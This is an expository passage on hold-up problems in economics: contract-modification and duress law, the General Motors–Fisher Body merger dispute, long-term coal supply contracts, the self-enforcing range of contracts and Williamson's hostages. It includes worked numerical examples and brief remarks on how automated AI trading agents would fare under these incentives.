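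The legal scholars Oren Bar-Gill and Omri Ben-Shahar would enforce any contract change produced by a credible threat, meaning a threat that its maker would carry out if the other side refused. Their argument starts after the threat has been made, when a company whose crew is about to leave wants to make a promise the crew will rely on. The company is worse off if the law won't enforce that promise.

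Elhauge replies that making a threat can itself make it credible. Strikers withhold work one day at a time. Each idle day costs the employer money at once, while the strikers lose money only later, if the employer sues or refuses to pay them. Holding out for another day can therefore be worthwhile, even if stopping work would never have been worthwhile without the prospect of a raise. Enforcing the resulting promises would encourage such strikes, and employers who expected them would offer lower pay at the start and invest less in canneries.

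The armed device raises the same issue. Elhauge treats a step taken to make a threat credible as contrived if nobody would have taken it without being able to announce the threat, and the builder would never have armed a device it had to keep secret. Once the device is armed, though, refusal leads to destruction whatever anyone says afterwards, so the harm might seem like something that would have happened anyway. As in the argument over causal decision theory, the disagreement is about whether to judge from the moment of the demand or from before it.

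### What contract law does with forced changes

American law has moved away from asking only whether the other side gave something new in return. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of the law, a change that benefits only one side of a contract other than a sale of goods is binding if it is fair in view of circumstances the parties didn't anticipate. A circumstance can count as unanticipated even if someone foresaw it, as long as the contract didn't adequately cover it. The Restatement's examples include a 17 per cent rise in costs and a better offer from another employer. For sales of goods, the Uniform Commercial Code requires changes to be made in good faith, and its official comment rules out changes extorted without a legitimate commercial reason.

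Economic duress applies to both new and changed contracts. The victim can cancel an agreement if an improper threat left it no reasonable alternative but to agree. Courts used to ask whether the threat had overcome the victim's free will, but now they ask whether the threatened act would have left the victim significantly worse off. A threat to break a contract isn't automatically improper, but it is if made in bad faith.

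*Austin Instrument v. Loral*, a 1971 New York case, is a leading example. Austin supplied gear parts Loral needed for radar sets it was making for the Navy. When Loral won a second Navy contract, Austin threatened to stop deliveries under the first unless Loral gave it all the gear-part orders for the second and paid more on the first, including for parts already delivered. Austin claimed its costs had risen. Elhauge finds this motive implausible, because a firm losing money on gear parts has little reason to insist on supplying more of them, and future costs can't explain a higher price for past deliveries.

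Even a real cost increase doesn't justify a demand of any size. In one of the *Restatement*'s examples, the price of metal rises and a supplier demands 75 cents for castings it had promised at 50. Rivals sell the same castings for 55 cents but would take months to deliver them, and the demand is improper. Elhauge reasons that a price increase should not exceed the minimum that would make the supplier willing to perform. By that standard, fishermen with a $90 offer could ask for little more than $90, although Elhauge's example allows them $100.

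Courts also look for an objective reason, so anger isn't enough. Some people would break a profitable contract out of spite, and a rule that ignores this will sometimes hurt the person they threaten. Elhauge defends the rule because anger is easy to fake, and because people may cultivate a temper to make their threats more believable.

The parties can't easily provide this protection themselves. If they write a clause forbidding changes, the threat that forces a higher price can also force an agreement to drop the clause. Only a court can make the forced promise unenforceable. But a court can help only if it knows what the parties originally agreed, so these rules do little for the seller in the running example, who has no enforceable price to defend.

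Who holds the money also matters. The Alaska company could promise $100 in May and refuse to pay it at the end of the season. If the men had insisted on cash at Pyramid Harbor, the company would have had to sue them to get it back, and they probably couldn't have repaid it.

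## Vertical integration: General Motors and Fisher Body

A manufacturer that depends on a supplier's factory can buy the factory, an option the Alaska company didn't have with its fishermen. Economists call this vertical integration, meaning that one firm owns successive stages of production. Their standard example is General Motors (GM), which in 1926 took full ownership of Fisher Body, the maker of its car bodies. Klein and colleagues argued that GM did so to escape hold-up, and textbooks repeated their account for some twenty years. In 2000 the journal that had published their paper carried three articles disputing the account and a defence by Klein.

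### The standard account

Early car bodies were mostly open and largely wooden. By 1919 manufacturers were moving to closed bodies with more metal, which needed stamping machines and dies shaped for one model. Fisher Body would have to invest in equipment of little use to anyone but GM, and GM could then threaten to buy elsewhere unless Fisher lowered its price.

To prevent this, GM signed a ten-year contract with Fisher in 1919, promising to buy substantially all its closed bodies from Fisher. The promise protected Fisher but tied GM to one supplier, so the contract also set the price. GM would pay Fisher's cost, not counting interest on capital, plus 17.6 per cent. Fisher couldn't charge GM more than it charged other car makers for similar bodies, or more than the average market price, and arbitrators would settle price disputes.

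Demand then grew much faster than the firms had expected. GM made about 587,000 vehicles in 1924 and 1,235,000 in 1926, while the closed-body share of the industry's sales rose from 43 to 72 per cent. This growth made the price formula generous to Fisher. Suppose Fisher spends $100 a year on wages and materials for every $100 of plant. The 17.6 per cent markup then brings in $17.60 to cover the plant and overheads, or $35.20 if Fisher doubles its output from the same plant. GM complained that the price was too high. According to Klein and colleagues, Fisher also refused to put its body plants next to GM's assembly plants. They say GM found the relationship intolerable by 1924 and began negotiations that led to the merger.

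In later articles Klein suggested why Fisher would refuse. When Fisher hired a worker or shipped bodies a long way, it could charge General Motors the wage or freight bill plus 17.6 per cent. Spending on machines or a nearby plant brought no such markup. By this account, the contract rewarded Fisher for using too much labour and building plants too far from General Motors.

### Where the plants were

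Ronald Coase's 1937 article *The Nature of the Firm* asked why some production takes place inside firms and some through markets. He had considered hold-up as an answer in 1932, but dropped it after businessmen told him that a customer could buy the specialised equipment itself and leave it in the supplier's factory. He also visited A. O. Smith, a Milwaukee company that made frames for GM with equipment specific to GM's cars. GM and A. O. Smith stayed on good terms for decades without merging. *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors* (Coase 2000) reports what he found when he went back to the records of the Fisher case with Brooks as his research assistant.

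The claim that Fisher put its plants far from GM's was wrong. Coase found that Fisher had put almost all its new body plants of 1922 to 1925 beside GM's assembly plants. Klein (2000), in *Fisher–General Motors and the Nature of the Firm*, found that 12 of the 14 assembly plants Fisher built or bought between 1919 and 1924 were near GM factories. Klein now argues that the contract worked well until 1924 and broke down in 1925, when GM wanted a large body plant beside its Buick works in Flint, Michigan. Fisher preferred to keep making Buick bodies in Detroit and ship them 57 miles to Flint.

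Scholars agree that Fisher resisted the Flint plant but disagree about why. Coase thinks the firms were arguing about who should pay for it. Freeland (2000), in *Creating Holdup through Vertical Integration*, points out that Fisher had its largest factory in Detroit and was also supplying Chrysler from there. Klein replies that GM had financed at least three earlier plants and could have financed this one, so money alone can't explain the deadlock. He thinks Fisher was using the years left on the contract to extract a large payment.

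Klein also concedes that a plant in Flint would have left Fisher vulnerable to GM. By the time it opened, the contract would have had about three years left, and GM could then have pressed Fisher for better terms because the factory had no other customer nearby. Fisher may therefore have refused to build either to hold up GM or to protect itself from being held up later. In the second case, the Flint dispute would be an example of underinvestment caused by fear of a hold-up by GM.

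The contract gave GM some flexibility as well. Brooks notes that it didn't say where new plants should go or who should finance them. If Fisher couldn't meet GM's orders "through lack of facilities or for other reasons", GM could buy bodies elsewhere, and in serious cases it could acquire its own body plants. Klein changed his argument again in 2007, pointing to a 1922 dispute over body plants for Chevrolet. He argued that Fisher had made GM pay for plants that Fisher was required to finance. Brooks replies that the contract didn't require Fisher to finance them.

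Klein's explanation of the timing is also incomplete. He argues that firms sign imperfect contracts because each expects the other to behave well to keep its future business, and that the surge in demand let Fisher gain more by cheating than by keeping GM's goodwill. But as he admits, higher demand also made GM's future business more valuable. He suggests that GM had become so dependent on closed bodies that Fisher could now threaten the whole company's earnings.

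### Methods, control and pay

There is little evidence that Fisher used inefficient methods. Coase notes that the testimony Klein relied on doesn't mention them, and that they would have cost Fisher money on its sales to other car makers. Freeland found no evidence of them in the documents. The contract required the most modern and economical methods. In his 2000 article, Klein points instead to Fisher's production for Buick in Detroit, which used more labour and transport than production in Flint would have.

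In *The Fable of Fisher Body*, the economists Ramon Casadesus-Masanell and Daniel Spulber questioned whether Fisher's equipment was specific to GM at all, since closed bodies in the 1920s still had wooden frames under a metal skin. Klein replies that closed bodies needed much more specialised equipment than open ones did. He cites industry spending on tooling, which rose from $12 million in 1921 to $36 million in 1928.

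GM's existing stake in Fisher is a bigger problem for the standard account. In 1919 GM had paid $27.6 million for 60 per cent of Fisher Body's shares. The shares didn't give GM control, because they were held in a voting trust whose four trustees, two from each side, all had to agree. The trust expired in October 1924. Freeland argues that GM could then have outvoted the Fisher brothers and ended any hold-up, and that its failure to do so shows there was none.

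Klein answers that GM still had only half the seats on Fisher's board and two of the seven on its executive committee, and that the outside shareholders might have sued if GM had abandoned a contract that favoured Fisher. Alfred Sloan, GM's president, testified nearly thirty years later that GM was "bound by a contract" and had to respect the minority shareholders. He was testifying in an antitrust case in which the government was trying to show that GM had bought Fisher to steer its glass orders to DuPont, a large GM shareholder, so he had reason to stress production problems. But a GM executive had already told Coase in 1932 that GM bought Fisher to get body plants built next to assembly plants.

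Freeland also suggests that the 1919 price formula may have lapsed in 1924, when the brothers negotiated new employment terms. Klein checked the letters behind this claim and found that they dealt only with the employment terms. In a May 1926 notice to shareholders, Fisher's directors treated the supply contract as still running and called it "exceedingly profitable". Klein's view is better supported, though the notice doesn't list the clauses still in force.

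Coase thinks it is absurd to claim that the Fisher brothers would have damaged a company they were helping to run. Fred Fisher had been on GM's executive committee since 1922, two of his brothers joined him there in 1924, and one became head of Cadillac in 1925. Under the 1924 terms, their bonuses also came from a GM share plan instead of Fisher Body's profits. Klein replies that the plan gave them only about 1.6 per cent of GM, while they still owned about 20 per cent of Fisher Body.

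These shares allow a rough estimate of the brothers' gain. If shipping to Flint cost an extra $1 and the added 17.6 cents was pure profit, the brothers' fifth of that profit was 3.5 cents. GM paid $1.176 and recovered 10.6 cents through its 60 per cent of Fisher, so it lost about $1.07, of which the brothers bore 1.7 cents. They gained less than 2 cents for every dollar wasted. Avoiding $1 of plant costs that the formula didn't cover was worth about 20 cents to them. So they had a real motive to avoid paying for a factory in Flint, but hardly any to waste money on freight.

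The record doesn't support claims that Fisher deliberately built in distant places or used wasteful methods. It does show a serious dispute in 1925 over the location and cost of one very large plant, which ended with the merger. Whether the dispute counts as hold-up depends partly on the definition. Klein's definition covers any use of an incomplete contract to take a partner's quasi-rent, while Coase saw the dispute as an ordinary business disagreement.

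The merger had other causes. In 1925 Chevrolet lost sales because Fisher couldn't supply enough bodies, while Fisher was adding capacity for Chrysler. Freeland shows that GM wanted above all to keep the Fisher brothers. It also wanted to design bodies and chassis together, keep Fisher's capacity away from its rivals, and stop the minority shares from reaching unfriendly buyers.

### Why ownership changes the bargain

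In 1986, Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart pointed out that it isn't obvious why a self-interested supplier would behave any better as a self-interested employee. They answered this objection with what is now called the property-rights theory of the firm, which Hart and John Moore extended in 1990. In this theory, owning an asset means holding the residual control rights, the rights to decide everything about it that contracts and the law leave open.

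In this theory, the parties invest, and then something comes up that their contract doesn't cover, so they bargain. If they fail to agree, the owner decides what happens to the asset and the other party has to manage without it. The owner therefore bargains from a stronger position and gets more of the return on its own investment, which gives it more reason to invest. The theory assumes that bargaining always ends in an efficient deal, so the only loss comes from too little investment beforehand.

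Suppose the seller in the running example adapts the unit in a workshop that either side could own. Adapting still costs 8 and adds 12. The buyer can now also spend 6 to prepare its factory for the unit, which adds 9. A court can verify neither investment. If both invest, the total after costs is 10 + 4 + 3 = 17.

When the two sides bargain, each gets what it could make without the other, plus half of whatever is left. A seller that owns the workshop could rework an adapted unit for another customer and get 6. A buyer that owns the workshop could bring in another worker and get 5 from its preparation. A party that doesn't own the workshop, or hasn't invested, gets nothing on its own.

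Adapting the unit adds 12 and costs the seller 8, while preparing adds 9 and costs the buyer 6. If the seller owns the workshop, it gets 6 of the 12 plus half of the rest, for a total of 9, so it adapts. The buyer gets only half of the 9 that preparing adds, or 4.5, so it doesn't prepare. If the buyer owns the workshop, it gets 5 of the 9 plus half of the rest, for a total of 7, so it prepares. The seller then gets only half of the 12, or 6, so it doesn't adapt.

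| Owner of the workshop | Seller's return on adapting (cost 8) | Buyer's return on preparing (cost 6) | Who invests | Total after costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seller | 9 | 4.5 | Seller | 14 |
| Buyer | 6 | 7 | Buyer | 13 |
| Both, each with a veto | 6 | 4.5 | Neither | 10 |

A buyer that buys the workshop protects its own investment but exposes the seller's to hold-up. One worthwhile investment is missing whichever of them owns the workshop. Here the seller should keep it, because the gain is 14 under the seller's ownership and 13 under the buyer's. If the buyer's preparation added 11 instead of 9, the buyer's ownership would be better, with a gain of 15. The price of the workshop can divide the gain between them, but it doesn't change which investments they make.

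The result depends on the bargaining rule. Under the outside option principle, ownership would not affect the price, because the seller's 6 is less than half of 22 and the buyer's 5 is less than half of 19. Neither side would invest, whoever owned the workshop.

Fisher Body's contract with GM didn't specify where new plants would go, so whoever controlled Fisher decided. Within weeks of agreeing to buy the rest of Fisher, GM announced the Flint plant, and in 1927 it closed the Detroit plant. Hart thought owning the factories also gave GM power over Fisher's employees, because they would struggle to find comparable factories elsewhere.

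### The brothers after the merger

GM couldn't buy the brothers' knowledge of the body business along with the factories. In the example, the buyer gains from owning the workshop only because it can bring in another worker. If only the seller can run the workshop, the buyer's fallback drops from 5 to 0, its return on preparing falls to 4.5, and neither side invests. Hart and Moore concluded that a person who is indispensable to an asset should own it. If the brothers were indispensable, this reasoning counts against the merger.

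Freeland's account of the next eight years shows how much leverage the Fisher brothers kept. The six had received about $68 million for their shares in 1926, mostly in GM stock, and invested heavily in the stock market. The Depression left them in debt, and in 1931 they sold 500,000 GM shares to pay it off. In 1933 they asked GM or DuPont for options on 200,000 GM shares at the current price of $40, which would let them profit from any recovery. The companies refused, and in March 1934 the brothers threatened to leave GM together.

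Sloan agreed to options on 100,000 shares. When lawyers advised that neither company could legally grant them, senior executives provided the options from their own holdings. According to a letter from that year, most of the executives at the meeting thought the demand was "almost a 'hold up'". They gave in because the brothers had kept the body business largely separate and few others at GM understood it. Sloan had allowed the separation, apparently to keep the brothers' loyalty. After the deal, GM took over the management of the division, the two eldest brothers retired, and the other four could exercise their options only in stages over three years.

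Klein had argued that a merger protects the buyer because a supplier's knowledge belongs to a whole team, whose members would find it hard to walk out together. But six brothers could do so easily. Klein replies to Freeland that the options were worth only about $1 million, compared with the $65 million that, by his count, the brothers got in 1926. He adds that the brothers had lost the GM shares that motivated them, so new options may have restored their incentive to work, much as companies reset executives' options after a market fall.

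Strong evidence suggests that the brothers extracted something by threatening to leave, but it doesn't show that the merger gave them this power. Their employment contracts had expired in 1924, two years before the merger. Both sides feared a break then, and GM offered bonuses meant to match the $7.5 million the brothers had earned from profit-sharing since 1919. Freeland treats the 1924 offer as an effort to keep valuable people and the 1934 episode as hold-up, although the brothers' leverage in both years came from their ability to leave. The merger may have made the threat stronger, since Freeland says large independent body makers had nearly disappeared by 1934. Klein, however, names two that were still important in the 1920s.

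### What integration costs

Klein thinks the property-rights theory misses the main benefit of a merger. The theory assumes costless renegotiation, but GM and Fisher spent months in a dispute while Buick bodies travelled by the expensive route. Once GM owned Fisher Body, it could give instructions and no longer needed a supply contract. Employees also owe their employer a legal duty of loyalty that independent suppliers don't owe their customers. Williamson adds that courts generally refuse to hear disputes within a firm that they would hear between firms. These points explain how GM settled the dispute over Flint, but none of them would have helped GM against employees who were free to resign.

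But integration also weakens the incentives of the people the buyer takes over. Klein regards this as its main drawback and expects firms to merge when a rigid contract would cost them more. His argument is also relevant to the long-term contracts between coal mines and power stations. Combining the goals of two AI systems goes further than merging two firms, because a merger of firms leaves the managers' interests as separate as before.

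The purchase price can add to the cost of integration. GM gave stock worth $136 million for Fisher shares that the market valued at $92.3 million. Klein sees the premium as the payment Fisher had been holding out for. But in 1927 Fred Fisher told Pierre du Pont, GM's chairman, that the company had contained hidden value, and that the accounts since the merger had borne this out. If he was right, part of the premium was a fair price for that value.

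A supplier may also lose its other customers. Ford, Hudson, Chrysler and Studebaker stopped buying from Fisher Body almost at once, because they expected GM to take all of Fisher's capacity. This was partly an advantage for GM, and Freeland thinks it hurt GM's rivals badly. Klein doubts that it did, since Chrysler's and Hudson's market shares were higher in 1927 than in 1925.

A firm can own part of what it depends on without buying the supplier. Ford used outside body makers until 1939, but it paid for the tooling specific to its cars and inspected its suppliers' accounts. Businessmen had described a similar arrangement to Coase in 1932. Klein doubts that such an arrangement would have settled the Flint dispute, because a customer that owns the dies still can't tell an independent supplier where to build its factory.

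## Long-term contracts: coal mines and power stations

General Motors ended its dispute by buying its supplier. American electric utilities depended on coal mines in a similar way, but most of them bought coal under contracts, some lasting decades. The economist Paul Joskow studied these contracts in several papers between 1985 and 1990, asking whether firms sign longer contracts when they have more to lose from hold-up.

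### Why a station depends on its mine

Coal is cheap for its weight, so freight can be a large part of what a utility pays for it. A utility can avoid the freight by building its station beside the mine and sending out electricity. But the station may then have no railway to bring in other coal, and the mine may have none to carry its coal to other customers. Stations further away also depend on their suppliers, though less, because engineers design boilers for coal with a particular heat, ash and sulphur content. The mine also depends on the station if it opened to serve that one customer, since it would struggle to sell a million tons a year to others at short notice.

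Joskow (1987), in *Contract Duration and Relationship-Specific Investments*, tested this on 277 contracts between utilities and coal suppliers. He recorded how many years the parties committed to at signing. He measured relationship-specific investment by whether the station stood beside the mine, how much coal it bought each year, and which region the coal came from. Region matters because the East has many mines and an active spot market for one-off purchases at the current price, while the West has a few large mines that sell coal of more varied quality.

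Joskow then used a regression to estimate how contract duration changes with each measure, holding the others constant. He found strong support for the theory. Where specific investments mattered more, the parties agreed the terms of future trade further ahead and relied less on repeated bargaining.

*The Determinants of Coal Contract Duration for the Powder River Basin* (Kerkvliet and Shogren, 2001) covers 89 contracts signed in that western coalfield between 1972 and 1984. Contracts were longer where the mine had invested more in reserves or the utility had built generating units for that coal. Contracts were shorter between firms that had dealt with each other before, perhaps because those firms had less need to put their promises in writing.

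These correlations don't establish that specific investment causes long contracts, because a thirty-year contract can also make a utility willing to build beside the mine. Kacker (2016), in *Regulation and Contract Design*, addressed this problem by comparing how utilities' coal buying changed under the Clean Air Act Amendment of 1990. The law limited sulphur emissions, which changed the kind of coal utilities wanted for a reason the contracting parties hadn't chosen. Kacker found wide support for the link between specific investment and the form of contract.

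Long contracts can protect power stations against price swings as well as hold-up. According to a mining-news article, *Research shows risk aversion determines coal contracting behavior of US power plants*, the economist Akshaya Jha found that stations facing more uncertain spot prices sign longer contracts and pay more for contract coal. By his estimate, power stations would together have saved an average of $2.9 billion a year by buying all their coal on the spot market. Some of that premium may pay for protection a utility would want even if it could switch mines freely.

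### Fixing the quantity and adjusting the price

Suppose a mine spends $20 a ton to dig coal and needs another $10 million a year to recover its investment. It breaks even if it sells one station a million tons a year at $30 a ton. If the station cuts its order to 500,000 tons, the mine loses $5 million a year. A minimum-take clause prevents this by requiring the buyer to take or pay for a stated quantity each year.

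The price is harder to settle for twenty years. Under a fixed price, the mine bears every increase in wages and fuel costs. A cost-plus price, which repays the mine's costs and adds a margin, gives it little reason to save money. A clause that follows the spot price of coal brings back the uncertainty the contract was meant to avoid. Joskow's *Price control in long term contracts* compared these methods using the clauses in a sample of actual contracts. The usual solution was an escalator, which adjusts a base price using published indexes of costs such as wages and materials.

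An escalator ties the contract price to the cost of mining, so the price can drift away from what coal sells for elsewhere. Even so, utilities and mines renegotiated contracts with escalators less often than fixed-price ones. But over two decades, utilities paid between 7 and 20 per cent less under fixed-price contracts.

In 1955 Tampa Electric signed a contract that combined several of these clauses. The company was building a coal-fired station in Florida and agreed to buy all the fuel for its first two units from one seller for 20 years. It promised to take at least 225,000 tons a year for each unit, at no less than $6.40 a ton, with a price escalator based on labour and other costs. Rasmusen (2016), in *Why Use Requirement Contracts?*, uses the deal to argue that the buyer often needs the protection more than the seller does.

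As in Goldberg's account of utility customers, the buyer is stuck with its supplier once that supplier has invested, because no rival will spend the same money to compete. In the mine example, suppose the coal is worth $50 a ton to the station and the two sides split the gain equally. The price is then $35, halfway between the $20 digging cost and the $50 value, and $5 more than the mine needs to cover all its costs. A station that signs before any mine has invested can have several mines compete for the contract, so it can pay closer to $30.

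Rasmusen also explains why Tampa Electric promised to buy all the coal it needed instead of a fixed amount. It didn't know how much electricity it would sell, and changing a fixed quantity later would have meant more bargaining. It could have kept the right to buy elsewhere, but the seller would then have expected to sell less and wanted a higher price per ton.

### When the market price moved

The Tampa contract broke down before the sellers had delivered any coal. They had spent $7.5 million preparing, and Tampa Electric had spent $3 million more on its station than an oil-burning one would have cost. The sellers then refused to deliver, saying the contract was void under antitrust law because it closed off too much of the Florida coal market. In December 1957 Tampa Electric found a replacement supplier at up to $8.80 a ton.

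The difference of up to $2.40 a ton suggests a motive. It came to as much as $840,000 on the 350,000 tons the station was expected to burn in 1958, though the escalator would have narrowed the gap. Tampa Electric lost in two courts before the Supreme Court ruled in 1961, nearly six years after the signing, that the contract was lawful.

Rising costs caused a similar dispute in Missouri. In 1967 Peabody Coal had agreed to supply a utility for ten years at a base price of $5.40 a ton, adjusted by an index. Its costs then rose faster than the index. Peabody refused the utility's offer of another dollar a ton and gave notice that it would stop delivering. In 1979 a Missouri appeals court upheld an order that Peabody keep supplying coal on the original terms.

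In Indiana, the buyer wanted to leave the contract. In 1978 the Northern Indiana Public Service Company agreed to buy about 1.5 million tons of coal a year for 20 years from the Carbon County Coal Company at $24 a ton. By 1985 the contract's escalator clause had raised the price to $44, and the utility could buy electricity from other companies for less than it cost to generate its own, so it stopped taking the coal. A jury awarded Carbon County $181 million, and a federal appeals court upheld the award in 1986. The court reasoned that a buyer who agrees to a fixed price accepts the risk that the market will fall.

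Cases that reach court are a poor guide to how most contracts fared. Joskow (1989), in *The performance of long term contracts*, followed coal contracts through the falling market of the 1980s. Prices under the older contracts were slow to fall, so many buyers kept paying more than they would have under a new one.

After the 1990 law, old contracts risked stopping utilities from switching to cleaner coal. Some economists blamed rigid contracts for keeping the savings from the law's tradable emission permits below their potential. Kosnik and Lange (2009) studied contracts renegotiated after the law changed and found evidence that somewhat contradicts this. Over two decades, renegotiations between utilities and mines don't look opportunistic under any type of price clause.

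### The self-enforcing range

In 1996 Klein offered an explanation of why most of these contracts hold and a few fail badly. Each party compares what it would gain by holding up the other with what it would lose. A contract holds as long as

G − D ≤ F + R

for both sides, where G is the party's gain from the hold-up, D is the damages it expects to pay, F is the present value of the future business it would lose with this partner, and R is the loss of business with others who hear about it. Klein called the conditions under which this is true the self-enforcing range. The parties choose terms that should keep them inside it in most circumstances, and hold-up happens when a large enough shock pushes one of them out.

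Suppose the buyer and seller in the running example trade a unit every year, and the buyer has promised 11 for each adapted one. If the buyer pays only 1, it gains 10 this year. No court can check the adaptation, so D is 0. If the seller then stops adapting, the buyer gets 9 a year from plain units instead of 11 from adapted ones. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, losing 2 every year from next year on is equivalent to losing 20 today. The gain of 10 is less than the loss of 20, so the buyer keeps its promise even if nobody else would learn that it had broken it.

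Now suppose the buyer has a 20 per cent chance of closing each year. The future business is worth only about 5.3, so the buyer pays 1. The buyer's character and the terms of the deal are unchanged, but the relationship is less likely to last.

Kosnik and Lange put the average length of a coal contract at about 14 years in the early 1980s and 8 years in the 1990s. By 2021 utilities were reluctant to commit for any length of time, and a consultant told S&P Global that they didn't know how much coal-fired power they would need, since a plant might close or lose out to natural gas. If a station might soon close, a mine can rely less on the station's promises, and the station can rely less on the mine's promise to treat it well in return for future orders.

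Price shocks change G. Suppose the station that buys a million tons a year at $30 can now get coal from other mines. Its future business and reputation are worth $8 million to it, and it expects to pay no damages. With one year left on the contract, it keeps paying the contract price unless the market price drops below $22. With five years left, and ignoring interest, it gains five times as much from the same price drop, so it breaks the contract once the market price is below $28.40. A long contract therefore needs more outside support than a short one.

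Courts can supply that support. If the station expects a judge to make it pay three quarters of the difference, it gains only a quarter as much by leaving. With five years left, it stays in the contract at market prices as low as $23.60. At a high enough market price, the mine would rather sell elsewhere.

### When the contract itself is the weapon

Either party can also use enforceable terms against the other. The parties write the terms for the conditions they expect, and after a large shock one side may gain by insisting on exactly what the contract requires. Klein interprets the Fisher Body contract, which had a fixed markup on costs, in this way.

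Suppose the market price falls to $15 a ton while the station still owes $30 and the mine still spends $20 on digging. Digging this coal is now wasteful. The mine earns $10 a ton over its digging costs, so a payment of $10 a ton would compensate it for closing. But if a court orders the station to keep buying, the station loses $15 on every ton and would pay nearly that much to be released. The mine can therefore demand close to $15 a ton, about $5 more than it would lose by stopping. On a million tons a year, the extra comes to about $5 million.

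Carbon County Coal asked for such an order, and the appeals court refused, partly because the mine would have used it to bargain for more money. The mine kept its damages. The utility therefore paid for the risk it had accepted, whereas an order would have let the mine charge it extra because it was trapped.

It's debatable whether insisting on agreed terms should count as hold-up. A buyer that would have benefited from the fixed price if the market had risen has little reason to complain when the market falls. That argument applies to the $10, since the station had promised the mine its margin. It doesn't apply to the extra $5, which the mine can get only because the contract has no sensible way to end. The parties could have prevented this by agreeing at the start on a cancellation fee equal to the mine's lost margin.

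### What agents trading automatically would have

Coal contracts work as well as they do because a court can check most of what they cover. Both sides can weigh coal and test it for sulphur, and the price escalators use published indexes. AI agents that buy and sell for firms could write similarly checkable contracts for some goods, such as hours of computing time or the number of records delivered, if neither side can alter the logs. The quality of a piece of analysis would be harder to check, and it is closer to the adaptation in the running example.

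Courts would help less with small trades. Tampa Electric could afford to take its case to the Supreme Court because it was buying coal for a power station. Almost nobody sues over a $50 loss, so D is close to 0 for an agent making thousands of small purchases, even if every term is verifiable and the firm behind it is easy to find.

The future business, F and R, depends on how firms set up their agents. An agent that handles one purchase and then shuts down has no later trade to lose, and one that can return under a new name has no reputation to protect. The owner has both, but they restrain the agent only if trading partners can trace its conduct to the owner and its objective includes the owner's later losses. If either condition fails, the right side of the inequality is close to 0, and any gain larger than the expected damages is enough for the agent to break the deal.

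Software that carries out a contract automatically, whatever either side later prefers, would remove the need for courts and reputation. But it would have the same effect as the order Carbon County Coal wanted, which would have forced the buyer to keep buying. An agent locked into buying at $30 when the market price is $15 would have to pay its partner to be released, and no judge could limit the payment to $10. Agents that rely on such software would need to write a cancellation fee into it before either side invests.

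## Hostages: collateral that makes a promise credible

A cancellation fee protects a coal mine only if the power station pays it. The mine would be safer if it already held something that the station wanted back. Economists call this a hostage, meaning something of value that a party loses if it breaks its promise. Williamson set out the idea in a 1983 article, *Credible Commitments*, and reworked it in his 1985 book. He compares hostages with threats, which also usually involve irreversible spending, but parties use hostages to support a trade and threats to gain an advantage over a rival.

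### Why a buyer would offer one

In Williamson's model, a buyer orders a product, learns what it can resell the product for, and then either takes delivery or cancels. The producer can use general-purpose equipment, which keeps its value in other uses but is expensive to run. Or it can use special-purpose equipment, which is cheaper to run, but part of its cost can't be recovered once it is installed.

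Suppose the resale value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. A unit costs 60 to make with the general-purpose equipment. The special-purpose equipment costs an unrecoverable 15, plus 20 for each unit made. Producers compete for the order, so the buyer pays whatever price lets the producer break even on average.

With special-purpose equipment and no hostage, the producer has to recover its 15 from the orders the buyer doesn't cancel, which it can do by charging 50. The buyer then takes delivery half the time, and the producer earns 30 over its running cost each time, or 15 on average. But the buyer cancels whenever the resale value is between 20 and 50, even though the product is then worth more than the 20 it costs to make.

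Now suppose the buyer hands over a hostage worth 15 to both sides, which the producer keeps if the buyer cancels. The producer gets 15 towards its equipment whether or not the buyer cancels, so it can charge 35. Cancelling costs the buyer 15, so it takes delivery whenever the resale value is above 20, which is exactly when production is worthwhile.

| Arrangement | Price | Buyer takes delivery if resale value is above | Buyer's average gain |
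| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General-purpose equipment | 60 | 60 | 8 |
| Special-purpose, no hostage | 50 | 50 | 12.5 |
| Special-purpose, hostage worth 15 to the buyer and 0 to the producer | 40 | 25 | 13.1 |
| Special-purpose, hostage worth 15 to both | 35 | 20 | 17 |

The producer breaks even in every row, so the buyer gets the whole benefit of offering a hostage. Williamson uses this to argue that a demand for security needn't mean a strong seller is bullying a weak customer. A customer who wants the price of 35 without offering a hostage is asking the producer to bear the cost of the customer's cancellations.

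### Which hostage, and who might keep it

The usual advice is to choose a hostage that is valuable to the giver and nearly worthless to the holder. In Williamson's example, a king who loves two daughters equally is better off offering the ugly one, because a captor who gains little from holding her has little reason to invent an excuse to keep her.

A hostage that only its giver values works well when it just has to show that the giver expects to keep its word. A producer worried about unreliable customers can ask for one, because a customer who expects to default won't pledge something it cherishes. But when honest customers will sometimes need to cancel, the producer also wants compensation, and a hostage that is worthless to the producer provides none. In the table, the buyer does barely better with such a hostage than with none. Williamson therefore concludes that a hostage meant to protect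 an investment should be worth as much as the investment to both sides, which also makes it worth seizing.

In the running example, suppose the buyer promises 15 for the adapted unit, which would leave each side with 7. Once the seller has adapted the unit, the buyer can offer 1 instead and save 14. A hostage prevents this only if the buyer values it at more than 14. If it is worth 16 to the buyer, offering 1 and losing the hostage leaves the buyer with 21 − 16 = 5, which is less than the 7 from paying the promised price.

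But now the seller can hold up the buyer by taking the 15 and then demanding another 15 for the hostage's return. The buyer would rather pay 15 than lose 16, so it ends with 22 − 15 − 15 = −8. The seller can also deliver a plain unit, claim that it is adapted, and threaten to keep the hostage unless the buyer pays, because no court can disprove the claim. The seller then earns 15 instead of 7, and the buyer has paid 15 for something worth 10.

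The buyer can resist the ransom more easily if the hostage is worthless to the seller, because the seller gains nothing by keeping it. If the hostage is cash, the seller can keep it and benefit. *Williamson (1983)* (2016), a set of online notes for economics students, rejects the whole argument, reasoning that the holder will keep or return the hostage according to what suits it at the time. That objection seems right for a single trade between strangers, but it is weaker when the seller has future business to lose or when a third party holds the hostage.

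Williamson describes several ways a producer can seize a hostage on a pretext. The producer can withhold information the buyer needs, or do only what the contract requires, until the buyer cancels. It can claim to have invested 15 when it spent less, and then provoke a cancellation. Even an honest producer can use the hostage as leverage when the two sides bargain over something the contract left out. A buyer who foresees this will offer less security or want a lower price.

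A lease can serve as a hostage. A franchise chain may own the land under its outlets and rent it to the franchisees for short periods, so a franchisee that loses its franchise also loses much of what it spent on the site. The chain does this to deter franchisees from cutting quality. Travelling customers judge all its outlets by the one they visit, so an outlet that cuts quality keeps the savings while the others share the loss of reputation. Williamson argues that franchisees would choose such an arrangement, but it still leaves an honest franchisee exposed to a chain that wants the site back.

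### The Canadian refiners

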